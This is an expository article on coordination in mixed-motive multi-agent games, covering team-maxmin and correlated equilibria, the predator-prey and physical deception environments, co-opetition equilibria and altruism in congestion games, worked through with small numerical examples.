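# Teams and self-interested agents in mixed-motive games: coordination, its failures and the learning methods reported to reduce them

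## Teams and self-interested agents in the same game: the setting and its terms

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests are neither identical nor fully opposed. Some of these games contain a team, meaning two or more players who receive the same reward for every outcome. The remaining players are self-interested, so each maximises only its own reward. A self-interested player does not necessarily want to harm the team. A rough example is two delivery robots from one firm that share a corridor with a robot from another firm. All three lose time in a jam, but only the first two have the same deliveries to make.

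Most of the experiments come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers want to know when self-interested agents help or hinder a team, and why teammates so often fail to coordinate even though their rewards are the same. They study the second question because a team that fails to coordinate can look much like a team that an outsider has beaten.

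### Markov games and teams

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as n players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each player i, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every step, all players choose their actions at once. These choices form the joint action a, which, together with the current state s, determines the probability of each possible next state s′ and the reward of every player. In many games, the players cannot see the whole state, and each acts on its own partial observation.

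This definition does not restrict how the reward functions relate to one another. The setting here adds the condition that a group of at least two players shares a single reward function R, while every other player j has its own Rⱼ. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, also require team members to have the same discount factor, because players with equal rewards but different discount factors can disagree about whether a small early reward is better than a large later one. They distinguish teams from the wider class of common-interest games, in which payoffs may differ but every player ranks the same joint plans above all others.

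Players who share a reward can still settle on choices that leave them all worse off than they could be. In a small example from Yongacoglu and colleagues, two players repeatedly choose option 1 or option 2. If both choose 2, each gains *a* points. If both choose 1, each loses *a*, and if they choose differently, each loses *a* + 1. Once both have settled on option 1, neither can do better by switching alone, although both would gain by switching together. With a discount factor β, staying with option 1 instead of option 2 lowers each player's total discounted reward by 2*a*/(1 − β) points, or 20*a* when β is 0.9. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term miscoordination for this kind of failure, in which agents with the same objective fall short of the best they could achieve jointly.

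*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places games on a range from pure common interest, where any gain for one player goes with a gain for the others, to pure conflict, where any gain for one goes with a loss for another. Mixed-motive games lie between these ends and make up a large part of the range. Of the 144 distinct games with two players, two options each and ranked outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict hardly exists outside two-player games, because when there is a third player, some pair typically has a reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

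In a game with a team and an outsider, teammates have purely common interests, but the team's relation to the outsider can fall anywhere on this range from near agreement to full conflict. Du and colleagues count even a contest between two teams with exactly opposite rewards as mixed-motive, since every player in it has both allies and enemies.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric preferences from identical ones. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences, but they are rivals. To be a team, agents must have identical preferences, as when they win a prize together or not at all. Few human groups meet this standard. Two footballers on the same side both want to win the match, for example, but each may also want to score the deciding goal. Designers of AI systems can give several agents exactly the same objective, which is one reason the strict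 definition is more useful for software than for people.

Whether agents share a reward or are rewarded individually changes their behaviour, even in the same environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes a foraging task in which two agents collect resources until none remain or time runs out. Under a shared reward, both agents gain a point whenever either collects something, and both receive a small penalty for each step. Their best plan is to divide the field and finish quickly. Under individual rewards, each agent gains only from what it collects itself. The agents' rewards are still symmetric, but an agent can now benefit from first taking the resources closest to its partner, even though the task then takes longer.

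### Three simulated games

The experiments repeatedly use three small computer games. Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced them in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) to test a learning method. The Farama Foundation maintains the current versions, along with other open-source software for reinforcement learning. In each game, round agents move about a flat map with fixed landmarks. An episode lasts 25 steps by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *MPE* documentation. Agents and landmarks start at random positions between −1 and 1 on each axis, so they are usually one or two units apart. At each step, an agent stays put or pushes itself left, right, up or down.

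In cooperative navigation, three agents, none of them self-interested, have to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the current version of the game, all agents receive a common reward that decreases as the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent, summed over the landmarks, increases. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of everything else. Two agents at the same landmark leave another uncovered, so the difficulty lies in working out who goes where. Agents that collide also lose one point per collision, so a collision between two agents leaves the third with a higher reward. The parameter `local_ratio` sets the weight of this penalty, and the three agents are strictly a team only when that weight is zero.

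Physical deception adds a self-interested opponent. In the default version, two teammates and one opponent move among two landmarks, one of which is the target. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, all agents observe the relative positions of the landmarks and of the other agents, but only the teammates know which landmark is the target. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary* gives the rewards. If D is the opponent's distance from the target and d is the nearer teammate's distance from it, each teammate receives D − d at every step and the opponent receives −D.

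Only one teammate needs to reach the target, so the other is free to mislead the opponent. Suppose the landmarks are one unit apart. If one teammate heads for the target while the other wanders off, the opponent can follow the first to the target, and the team's reward drops to zero. If the teammates occupy both landmarks, an opponent that cannot tell their roles apart cannot work out which landmark is the target. Wherever it then stands on the line between the landmarks, its distance from the target averages half a unit, and the team averages half a point per step.

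In the Farama Foundation's predator-prey game, *Simple Tag*, a team of three predators chases one prey around two obstacles. The predators' top speed is 1.0 and the prey's is 1.3, so a lone predator cannot win a straight chase, and the predators do better if they cut the prey off. Lowe and colleagues also tried a harder version with prey twice as fast as the predators. Each contact with the prey is worth ten points. The written rules do not make clear which predator gets them, but in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* every predator does. If two predators touch the prey in the same step, all three receive 20 points and the prey loses 20. The predators therefore form a team in the strict sense. They observe the prey's velocity but not each other's, so each must judge its teammates' movements from their positions.

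The prey also loses points for moving too far from the centre, since it could otherwise run off the map and keep going. The penalty begins 0.9 units from the centre on either axis, reaches one point at 1.0 units and then rises to a maximum of ten.

The software's labels can be confusing because "adversary" refers to different roles in different games. In physical deception, the "adversary" is the lone self-interested agent, but in predator-prey the three predators are the "adversaries" and the prey is the "good agent". Lowe and colleagues reverse the predator-prey labels, calling the fleeing prey the adversary of the cooperating predators.

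In both games with an opponent, the interests of the two sides are almost completely opposed. In physical deception, adding one teammate's reward to the opponent's cancels the two D terms and leaves −d, which depends only on where the teammates stand. Agents in this game pass through one another, so the opponent cannot block the teammates' way. For any given moves by the teammates, each of them therefore loses exactly what the opponent gains by moving closer to the target. In predator-prey, the same sum leaves only the prey's penalty at the edge of the map.

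These games can therefore measure how much an opponent hinders a team and how well the team copes, but the opponent can hardly help the team except by playing badly. Help requires overlapping interests, as among foragers. Suppose a team of two gathers resources in a field. The team earns one point for each item its members collect and loses a fraction of a point for every step until the field is empty. A self-interested third forager takes items the team would have collected, but it also empties the field sooner. If it takes three items and shortens the game by fifteen steps, the team loses 3 points from the missing items. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, it saves only 1.5 points and is worse off. With a penalty of 0.3, the same behavior by the third forager saves the team 4.5 points and leaves it better off.

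### How the agents learn

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, usually by assigning a probability to each action. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counted less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Lowe and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a catch on the last of 25 steps counts about 29 per cent as much as one on the first.

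An agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return. In actor-critic methods, the policy is called the actor, and a second function, the critic, estimates the return from a given action in a given situation. Training makes actions with high estimates more likely. The critic does not choose actions, so the agent can act without it after training.

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method and treats the others as part of its environment. An independent learner may observe the whole state of the game, as in the work of Yongacoglu and colleagues, but it does not observe the other players' actions and can learn without any information that other players exist. The method takes little computation and extends easily to large groups.

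Its main weakness is that the environment keeps changing. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an agent that always plays rock, but the opponent is also learning, and once it moves away from rock, paper is no longer the best reply. To the learner, the same action in the same situation now produces different results for no visible reason. Lowe and colleagues point out that stored experience also loses its value, because it records how the environment responded when the other agents had different policies.

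Teams also have a problem assigning credit because, as Du and colleagues explain, a single shared reward doesn't identify which member earned it. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, one forager walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another. The team's reward goes up, so training reinforces the first forager's mistake.

Lowe and colleagues work out how quickly the difficulty grows with team size. In their simple case, each of n agents chooses between two actions with equal probability, and they earn a point only if all of them choose the first action. In any other round, the reward is zero and the agents learn nothing. The probability that a single round moves the policies in the right direction is therefore 0.5 to the power of n, which is one in four for two agents and about one in a thousand for ten.

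Centralised training with decentralised execution is a common remedy for both problems. The critic can use all agents' observations and actions during training, while each policy uses only its own agent's observations during play. In Lowe and colleagues' version, agent i has a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where x can simply be all agents' observations. Once the critic has all the actions as inputs, the probability of the next state no longer depends on which policies produced them. This removes one source of apparent change, but the long-run value of an action still shifts as the other agents' policies change.

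The separate critics matter for games with outsiders because methods that train one critic for everybody assume a single reward, whereas a critic per agent also works when some agents are allies and others opponents. The approach requires a distinct training phase and, in its basic form, knowledge of the other agents' policies, including those of opponents. That information is available in a simulation, but a real competitor is unlikely to share it, so Lowe and colleagues also describe a variant in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their observed behaviour.

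### What "help" and "hinder" can mean

Whether a self-interested agent helps or hinders a team depends on which alternative it is compared with. Experimenters can remove the agent, change its reward, or change what it and the team can do, and these comparisons may lead to different conclusions.

The most obvious test is to remove the agent. This shows the total effect of the agent's presence, including any help it provides as an extra agent and any space it takes up. But removal also changes the task, and can leave the others with nothing to do, as when predators have no prey. It can also make raw scores misleading. In physical deception, each teammate receives D − d when the opponent is present and −d when it is absent. Since −d is never greater than D − d, the opponent would appear to help the team. A sound comparison needs a measure that means the same thing in both versions, such as how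 close the team gets to the target.

Another comparison changes only the agent's reward, from its own to the team's, and keeps its speed and observations the same. This separates the effect of self-interest from the effect of having one more agent. Suppose the third forager saves fifteen steps when it works for itself but would save twenty with the team's reward, because it would then leave the nearest items to its partners. The team is fifteen steps better off than it would be without the forager, but five steps worse off than if the forager had the team's reward. However, Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a shared one. Switching to the team's reward therefore changes how hard it is for the agent to learn as well as what it aims at, and the agent may serve the team worse as a result.

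The remaining comparison keeps all rewards fixed and varies how an agent can influence others. An experimenter can test the same agent with and without the ability to send messages, and the difference shows how much of its effect comes from communication. The standard versions of physical deception and predator-prey do not allow this comparison because no agent in them can send messages.

An experimenter can also hold the agent fixed and vary the team, either freezing the teammates' policies or letting them adapt. In physical deception, for example, a team might cover both landmarks but always send the same member to the target. An opponent that has learned this habit can follow that member every time, and a frozen team will keep losing. A team that can adapt may swap the two roles, so that the opponent's knowledge no longer helps it and may even mislead it. The damage to the frozen team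 measures how exploitable its habits were, while the damage that persists after adaptation better indicates what the opponent can do to a team that responds to it.

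## What theory says about a team facing a self-interested opponent

In physical deception and predator-prey, the team loses whatever the opponent gains by its own moves. A game is zero-sum when the two sides' rewards add up to zero in every outcome. In such a game, a self-interested opponent behaves like a hostile one, because it can raise its own reward only by lowering the team's.

The basic solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy can be random, such as picking each of two actions half the time. In a zero-sum game between two individuals, a player's expected reward is the same in every Nash equilibrium, and it equals the most that the player can guarantee itself against an opponent that knows its strategy. For a team of separate players, expected reward can differ widely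 between Nash equilibria, and even the best one may give the team less than it could earn if a single player made all its moves.

### A matching game

Suppose two teammates and an opponent each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The team wins a point if the teammates pick the same number and the opponent picks the other. Otherwise it gets nothing. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses the same game with the opponent's labels swapped, so the team wins when all three players' pennies match.

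One Nash equilibrium is for all three players to pick 1. The team earns nothing, and a teammate that switches alone still earns nothing because the two teammates no longer match. The opponent has no reason to switch either. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, prove that the worst Nash equilibrium for a team can be arbitrarily worse than the best, even with two teammates, two actions each and rewards of only 0 or 1.

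The teammates can do better by choosing at random. Suppose they independently pick 1 with probabilities x and y. If the opponent picks 0, the team wins with probability xy, and if the opponent picks 1, the team wins with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). An opponent that knows x and y will choose whichever number gives the team the smaller chance of winning. The product of the two chances is x(1 − x) times y(1 − y). Neither factor can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller chance is at most 1/4. The teammates reach this limit if each flips a fair coin to choose a number.

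*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which team members randomise independently, using the strategies that guarantee the team the highest expected reward. According to Basilico and colleagues, this equilibrium always exists in finite zero-sum games with one opponent, is unique except in degenerate cases, and is the best Nash equilibrium for the team. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies, under some conditions on the strategies and rewards.

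If both teammates instead follow a single coin that the opponent cannot see, picking 1 on heads and 0 on tails, they always match. The opponent guesses their number half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2. No strategy guarantees more, because an opponent that picks at random guesses any matching pair's number half the time. Theorists call such a strategy correlated because the teammates' random choices depend on a shared signal. Unlike private coins, a shared coin hides each teammate's choice from the opponent without hiding it from the other teammate.

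The private-coin equilibrium is also vulnerable to the teammates changing strategy together. If the opponent also tosses a fair coin, neither teammate can gain by changing its strategy alone, but they could both switch to 1 and win half the time, at least until the opponent noticed and picked 1 too. Farina uses this to show that the order of commitment matters. If the teammates must fix their independent strategies first, they can secure only 1/4, but if the opponent must fix its strategy first, they can secure 1/2. With a shared coin they secure 1/2 either way. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, note that when teammates randomise independently, there may be no equilibrium in which neither side as a whole can gain by changing its strategy.

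### Covering two landmarks

Physical deception rewards a different kind of coordination, because the teammates do better standing at different landmarks. In a one-move version, the two landmarks are one unit apart and equally likely to be the target. The opponent sees where the teammates stand and then chooses its own position. As before, each teammate's reward is the opponent's distance from the target minus the nearer teammate's distance from it.

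If each teammate tosses its own fair coin to pick a landmark, they cover both landmarks only half the time. A quarter of the time, both stand at the wrong one, a full unit from the target. The coins do not depend on the target, so the opponent learns nothing from the teammates' positions, and its distance from the target averages half a unit. The team's average reward is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. If the teammates instead use one shared coin toss to decide who goes where, they always cover both landmarks and their reward averages 1/2.

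These are the same figures as in the matching game, but here the team can reach 1/2 without a coin if one teammate always takes the left landmark and the other the right. This works because the opponent has to guess the target, and a fixed division of the landmarks doesn't reveal it. In the matching game, the opponent has to guess the teammates' common number. It soon learns a fixed choice, and the team then loses every round.

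A shared signal, which some learning methods supply during training, becomes useful when the teammates' roles depend on the target, because the teammates then need to swap roles unpredictably and still cover both landmarks. But failing to cover both landmarks does not by itself show that a team needed a shared signal, since the team may simply have failed to settle on a convention.

### How much a team can lose

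Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the team's reward with correlated strategies divided by its reward in the team-maxmin equilibrium. This ratio measures how much the team loses by acting independently. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and there are n players, including the opponent, with m actions each, the ratio is at most m^(n−2), and some games reach that limit. For two teammates with two actions each, the limit is 2, and the matching game reaches it. For four teammates with ten actions each, the limit is 1,000.

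The proof of the limit also gives the team a way to act when it has a good correlated plan but no shared signal. One teammate plays each of its actions as often as the plan prescribes. Every other teammate chooses with equal probability among all the actions the plan assigns to it. The team then keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of the correlated reward. In the matching game, this means that the two teammates each flip a private coin instead of sharing one.

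In games with several moves, teammates may also learn different things as play goes on. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that cannot communicate, teams that can confer only before play, and teams that can also exchange private messages during play.

In one example, the opponent first picks one of m options. A teammate called the spy sees this choice but has no action of its own. The team wins if every other teammate then picks the same option as the opponent without having seen it. If the spy can send messages during play, the team always wins. If the teammates can confer only beforehand, they can agree on one random option, but they don't know what the opponent will pick, so they win with probability 1/m. With no communication, each teammate has to guess separately. With two options and two teammates besides the spy,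 the chances of winning in these three cases are 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

The losses from limited communication can become very large in longer games. Celli and Gatti construct games with L possible endings in which a team with full communication earns L/2 times as much as one with none. In another construction, the fully communicating team earns √L times as much as one that can confer only before play.

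Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. Celli and Gatti also generated random three-player games, 20 for each setting, with two actions at every move and final rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In games with 2¹¹ endings, teams with full communication earned on average less than twice as much as teams that only conferred beforehand, although the worst-case ratio for games of that size is more than 45. Random rewards probably understate the problem for teams that need exact coordination, because randomly generated games usually offer many fairly good outcomes, whereas the matching game gives no reward for a near miss.

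### Agreeing on a plan before play

Farina describes a team conferring before a game as writing plans and sealing them in envelopes. Each envelope holds a complete joint plan, which specifies what every member will do in every situation it might face. The members agree on the probability of using each envelope and draw one just before the game. They can do this without meeting by using a common clock to seed a random number generator, which gives them all the same result. The members must know who their partners are, so hidden-role games, where players may not know this, require other equilibrium concepts.

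A secret agreement can also protect information that a teammate must send publicly. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one teammate privately sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and then announces a bit to everyone. The other teammate and the opponent each guess the original bit. The team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong.

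Without a shared signal, the team can win only a quarter of the time, because any announcement that helps the partner helps the opponent just as much. If the teammates share a secret coin flip, they can agree that the announcement will be true on heads and false on tails. The partner then always knows the original bit, while the opponent can only guess, and the team wins half the time. Kartik and colleagues study the same conflict between signalling and secrecy in games where two teams influence a changing system and actions that inform a teammate may also inform the other team.

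In calculations, theorists often treat a team that confers only beforehand as one player with an imperfect memory. When this player makes the second member's move, it has forgotten what only the first member saw. Carminati and colleagues prove that games with such a team are equivalent to games with such a player. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses the connection to study how much a player loses by forgetting, applying results about uncorrelated teams, including results on security games with several defenders.

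Good plans can be fairly simple. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, ran experiments on small versions of poker, liar's dice and the bidding game Goofspiel. The team often needed only a handful of joint plans to reach its best possible reward, even though at most one teammate randomised within each plan.

The members also have to follow the plan once they have drawn it. Teammates need no extra incentive to do so because they share the gains from coordinating, as Farina, Celli and colleagues explain in an earlier paper, *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*. That explanation no longer holds when the teammates' rewards differ.

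### When the members' rewards differ

*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) studies players who face a common opponent but have different reward functions. Zhang calls them a team, but "allies" is clearer here because they do not share a reward. The main example is the game of chicken, in which each of two allies either dares or yields. The table gives ally 1's reward first.

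| | Ally 2 yields | Ally 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ally 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ally 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The opponent hardly matters in this example because one of its two actions is always better for it. The table shows the allies' rewards when the opponent plays that action.

An analyst who treats the allies as one player ignores how they divide the total and assigns each ally the average reward. Each then receives 6 if both yield, 4.5 if only one dares and 0 if both dare. Yielding is always better in this averaged game, so the analyst recommends that both yield, for a total of 12. But in the real game, each ally can get 7 instead of 6 by daring while the other yields, so neither has reason to comply.

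The real game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one ally dares while the other yields, and the total payoff is 9. In the third, each ally independently dares with probability 1/3, and the expected total is 84/9, or about 9.3.

Zhang's alternative is the co-opetition equilibrium, which consists of a joint plan for the allies and an opponent's strategy that is a best reply to that plan. A mediator draws a joint action from the plan and privately tells each ally only its own part. In equilibrium, no ally can gain by disobeying its instruction, given what the instruction reveals about the others. The plan cannot include instructions for the opponent, which would have no reason to follow them.

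In the best such plan for chicken, there is a 1/2 chance that both allies are told to yield, a 1/4 chance that only the first is told to dare, and a 1/4 chance that only the second is. An ally told to dare knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An ally told to yield knows that the other will yield with probability 2/3 and dare with probability 1/3. If it obeys, it expects (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 14/3. If it dares, it expects 2/3 × 7, which is also 14/3, so it gains nothing by disobeying.

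The expected total is (1/2 × 12) + (1/2 × 9) = 10.5, compared with about 9.33 in the best Nash equilibrium. The allies cannot use the best outcome more often, because an ally told to yield would then gain by daring. Each ally must also see only its own instruction, because an ally that knew both were told to yield would dare.

### How large is the loss from ignoring the differences?

To measure the loss from treating the allies as one player, Zhang compares their total payoff in the best co-opetition equilibrium with their total payoff after they abandon the averaged game's recommendation. Zhang proves that the difference can grow without limit, but assumes that every ally who would gain by switching does so at the same time.

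In the chicken game, both allies then dare and get nothing, so the loss is 21/2. Zhang defines the loss as a difference, so it is finite here. Zhang's proof gives it as infinite, which would be true only of a ratio. If only one ally switches, the other does best to keep yielding, and the allies get a total of 9 and lose only 3/2.

To make the loss grow, Zhang uses a family of chicken games with a parameter m greater than 5 (the original game has m = 7). If one ally dares and the other yields, the first gets m and the second gets m − 5. If both yield, each gets m − 1, and if both dare, each gets 0. The best plan that the allies will follow gives them a total of 2m − 2 − 6/(m − 3). If both switch at once, they lose all of it. If they switch one at a time, they stop at a total of 2m − 5, so the loss is 3 − 6/(m − 3), which is always below 3. For m = 100, the allies lose about 198 by switching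 at once and about 2.9 by switching one at a time.

Learning agents could plausibly switch at the same time, since they often update their policies together. But they would probably not both keep daring, because each could gain by yielding. If they kept switching together, they would alternate between both daring and both yielding, with an average total of m − 1. The loss would be smaller than Zhang's figure but still grow with m.

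In other games, the loss can be unlimited even if the allies switch one at a time. Suppose two allies each choose red, blue or green. If both choose red, each gets 100. If both choose green, each gets 99, and if both choose blue, each gets 1. If one chooses blue and the other chooses red, the one that chose blue gets 101 and the other gets nothing. With any other combination, both get nothing.

Averaging the rewards leads to recommending red to both allies. One ally then switches to blue to gain a point, and the other follows to raise its reward from 0 to 1. They end with a total of 2, although staying at green would have given them 198. Raising the rewards for red and green can make this loss arbitrarily large. Zhang's general conclusion therefore holds without simultaneous switching, but the chicken games do not establish it.

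An analyst can safely treat some allies as one player even when their rewards differ. Zhang shows that this is safe in zero-sum games if, whenever an ally changes its action, its own reward changes by a fixed positive share of the change in the group's reward. Two allies that split every gain and loss 70:30 meet this condition. The allies in chicken do not, because daring when the other yields raises an ally's own reward from 6 to 7 but lowers the total from 12 to 9.

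### How hard it is to find these strategies

More communication raises the reward a team can achieve, and Farina notes that it also tends to make the best strategy easier to compute. The table lists the main results. A polynomial-time method's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists know of no such method for NP-hard problems or for PPAD-complete problems, which are as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game.

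| What the players seek | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best independent strategies in a one-step game | NP-hard | Basilico and colleagues |
| Best correlated strategy in a one-step game | Polynomial in the size of the reward table | Basilico and colleagues |
| Best plan agreed before a game with many moves | NP-hard | Celli and Gatti |
| Best plan with private messages during play | Polynomial in the size of the game tree | Celli and Gatti |
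| Any co-opetition equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Zhang |
| Best co-opetition equilibrium for the allies | NP-hard in general, polynomial if their incentives are proportional | Zhang |

Independent strategies are hard to optimise because the probability of a joint action is the product of the teammates' separate probabilities. A change by one teammate may help only if another changes too, so a search that improves one strategy at a time can stop short of the best combination. With a correlated strategy, the team sets the probability of each joint action directly and can find the best values by linear programming. The reward table still grows exponentially with the number of teammates.

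Even in small games, good strategies are harder to compute for teammates who act independently than for those who can coordinate. Basilico and colleagues describe a method that searches for nearly optimal independent strategies. For two teammates with ten actions each and rewards between 0 and 1, it needs more than 2⁸⁷ iterations to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. In the random three-player games of Celli and Gatti, their algorithm for teams with private messages could solve games with more than 16,000 endings within an hour, compared with more than 2,000 for their algorithm for plans agreed beforehand. Their algorithm for independent strategies scaled poorly.

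NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some games are much easier. Farina and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that a team can compute its best advance plan for Goofspiel in polynomial time. Carminati and colleagues find more generally that the difficulty depends on how much the teammates' private information differs. The size of their representation of a team's strategies is at most about |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of positions in the game, b is the largest number of actions at any point and k measures the difference in information. Teams whose members see nearly the same things can therefore solve much larger games. If the opponent is also a team, Carminati and colleagues place the general problem in a class believed to be harder than NP.

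Finding some Nash equilibrium can be easier than finding the best one. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) studies teams whose members act independently against one opponent. Related work by Kalogiannis and colleagues (2022) covers adversarial team Markov games, in which such a team faces one opponent over many steps. That work gives a method for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the most any player could still gain by deviating.

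In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, Kalogiannis and Panageas later found another tractable class of games that mix cooperation and competition. Each player's reward is a sum of separate interactions with individual others, all rewards add up to zero, and in every state a single player controls the next state. If the players compute a type of correlated equilibrium and then act independently, each keeping their action probabilities from it, the result is close to a Nash equilibrium. This fails if two or more players control the next state. Predator-prey is outside the class because every agent's movement changes the state.

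The main limitation of these guarantees for learning is that they do not ensure that the equilibrium is good for the team. A method that led all three players in the matching game to pick 1 would have found an exact Nash equilibrium, but the team would have received nothing. Stable policies are therefore not evidence that teammates have coordinated well, and experimenters need to compare the team's reward with what its members could achieve jointly.

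Training allies on a common reward does not solve the problem if they will later act on different rewards. Zhang points out that such training optimises the total reward without accounting for each ally's reasons to deviate, which is safe only if each ally's incentives are proportional to the group's. According to Zhang, no existing multi-agent learning algorithm computes a co-opetition equilibrium in the general case.

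## What theory says about groups that mix team players and self-interested players

An outsider has more opportunity to help a team in a congestion game than in a zero-sum game, because the players' interests overlap. Each player chooses among shared resources, such as roads or computer servers, and a resource works less well as more players choose it. Everyone gains when players spread out across the resources, but each player would rather someone else used the slower ones.

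The price of anarchy is the usual measure of how much self-interest harms a group. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any arrangement. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as possible. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the highest ratio of any game in the class. The results differ between nonatomic games, in which each player is a negligible part of the traffic, and atomic games, in which a single player noticeably changes the cost of using a road.

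### Pigou's two roads

The standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two towns. The first always takes an hour. The second takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of travellers on it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it. If everyone is self-interested, everyone uses the second road, because it is never slower than the first, and the trip takes them all an hour.

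If a share x takes the second road, the average cost is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the travellers then have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

Suppose half the travellers form a team, while the other half remain self-interested and stay on the second road. The result depends on whose costs the team minimises.

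| What the first half minimises | Average cost to that half | Cost to the other half | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each traveller's own cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone's total cost | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Its members' total cost | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

A team that minimises everyone's cost sends all its members down the first road. The overall average cost falls to its minimum, but the members' own cost stays the same and only the outsiders benefit. A team that minimises only its own members' cost sends half of them down each road. The second road then carries three quarters of the traffic and has a cost of 0.75, so the members' average cost is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875.

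Whatever the team's size, outsiders free-ride on it, benefiting from its restraint without exercising any themselves. If a share α of the traffic belongs to a team that looks after its own members, the average delay is 1 − α/4 for members and 1 − α/2 for outsiders, so each outsider gains twice as much as the average member. A member who could leave would do better outside. Software designers can prevent agents from leaving by fixing their rewards, but people or firms that join a team voluntarily may not stay.

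Without the outsiders, all the members could take the second road with a travel time of 0.5, so the outsiders add 0.375 to the members' average travel time. If the outsiders joined the team instead, the average for everyone would be 0.75. Only 0.125 of the increase therefore comes from the outsiders' self-interest, and the other 0.25 comes from the extra traffic.

### Routing part of the traffic centrally

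In *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2004), Tim Roughgarden studied a planner who routes a share α of the traffic before the remaining travellers choose their own routes. On parallel roads, the planner can calculate the best arrangement for all the traffic, then use its share to fill the roads that are slowest in that arrangement, each up to its ideal load. Roughgarden proved that total travel time is then at most 1/α times the minimum, or 4/(3 + α) times if each road's travel time rises linearly with traffic. In the linear case, a planner who controls half the traffic can therefore keep total travel time to at most 8/7 of the minimum.

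In Pigou's example, a team that minimises all travellers' cost can bring the average cost to its minimum if it makes up half the traffic. With a quarter of the traffic, it can bring the average down to 0.8125, the same figure that a team of half the travellers reaches when it minimises only its own members' cost.

These guarantees do not extend to all networks. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (2010), Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer construct networks with one origin and one destination in which no central strategy can keep the price of anarchy below a fixed limit, however small the self-interested share.

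### Altruists among self-interested travellers

Adding altruists makes traffic worse on some networks. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies a mixture of fully selfish travellers and fully altruistic ones, such as benevolent self-driving cars. A selfish traveller picks the road with the lowest delay ℓ(x), where x is the traffic on it. An altruist picks the road with the lowest ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), where the second term is the delay the traveller causes to others on the road.

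Brown's worst case needs only three roads. With linear costs and an even split between altruists and selfish travellers, road 1 always costs 2, road 2 costs 2x and road 3 always costs 1. The altruists can use only roads 1 and 2, while the selfish travellers can use all three.

If the altruists behaved selfishly, they would all take road 2, the others would take road 3, and everyone's cost would be 1. No arrangement has a lower total cost. But with half the traffic on road 2, its marginal cost is 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as road 1's, so the altruists are willing to move to road 1 to relieve road 2. Selfish travellers from road 3 then take their place, and the cost of road 2 is 1 as before. The altruists' cost is now 2, the selfish travellers' cost is still 1, and the average has risen to 1.5 with no one better off.

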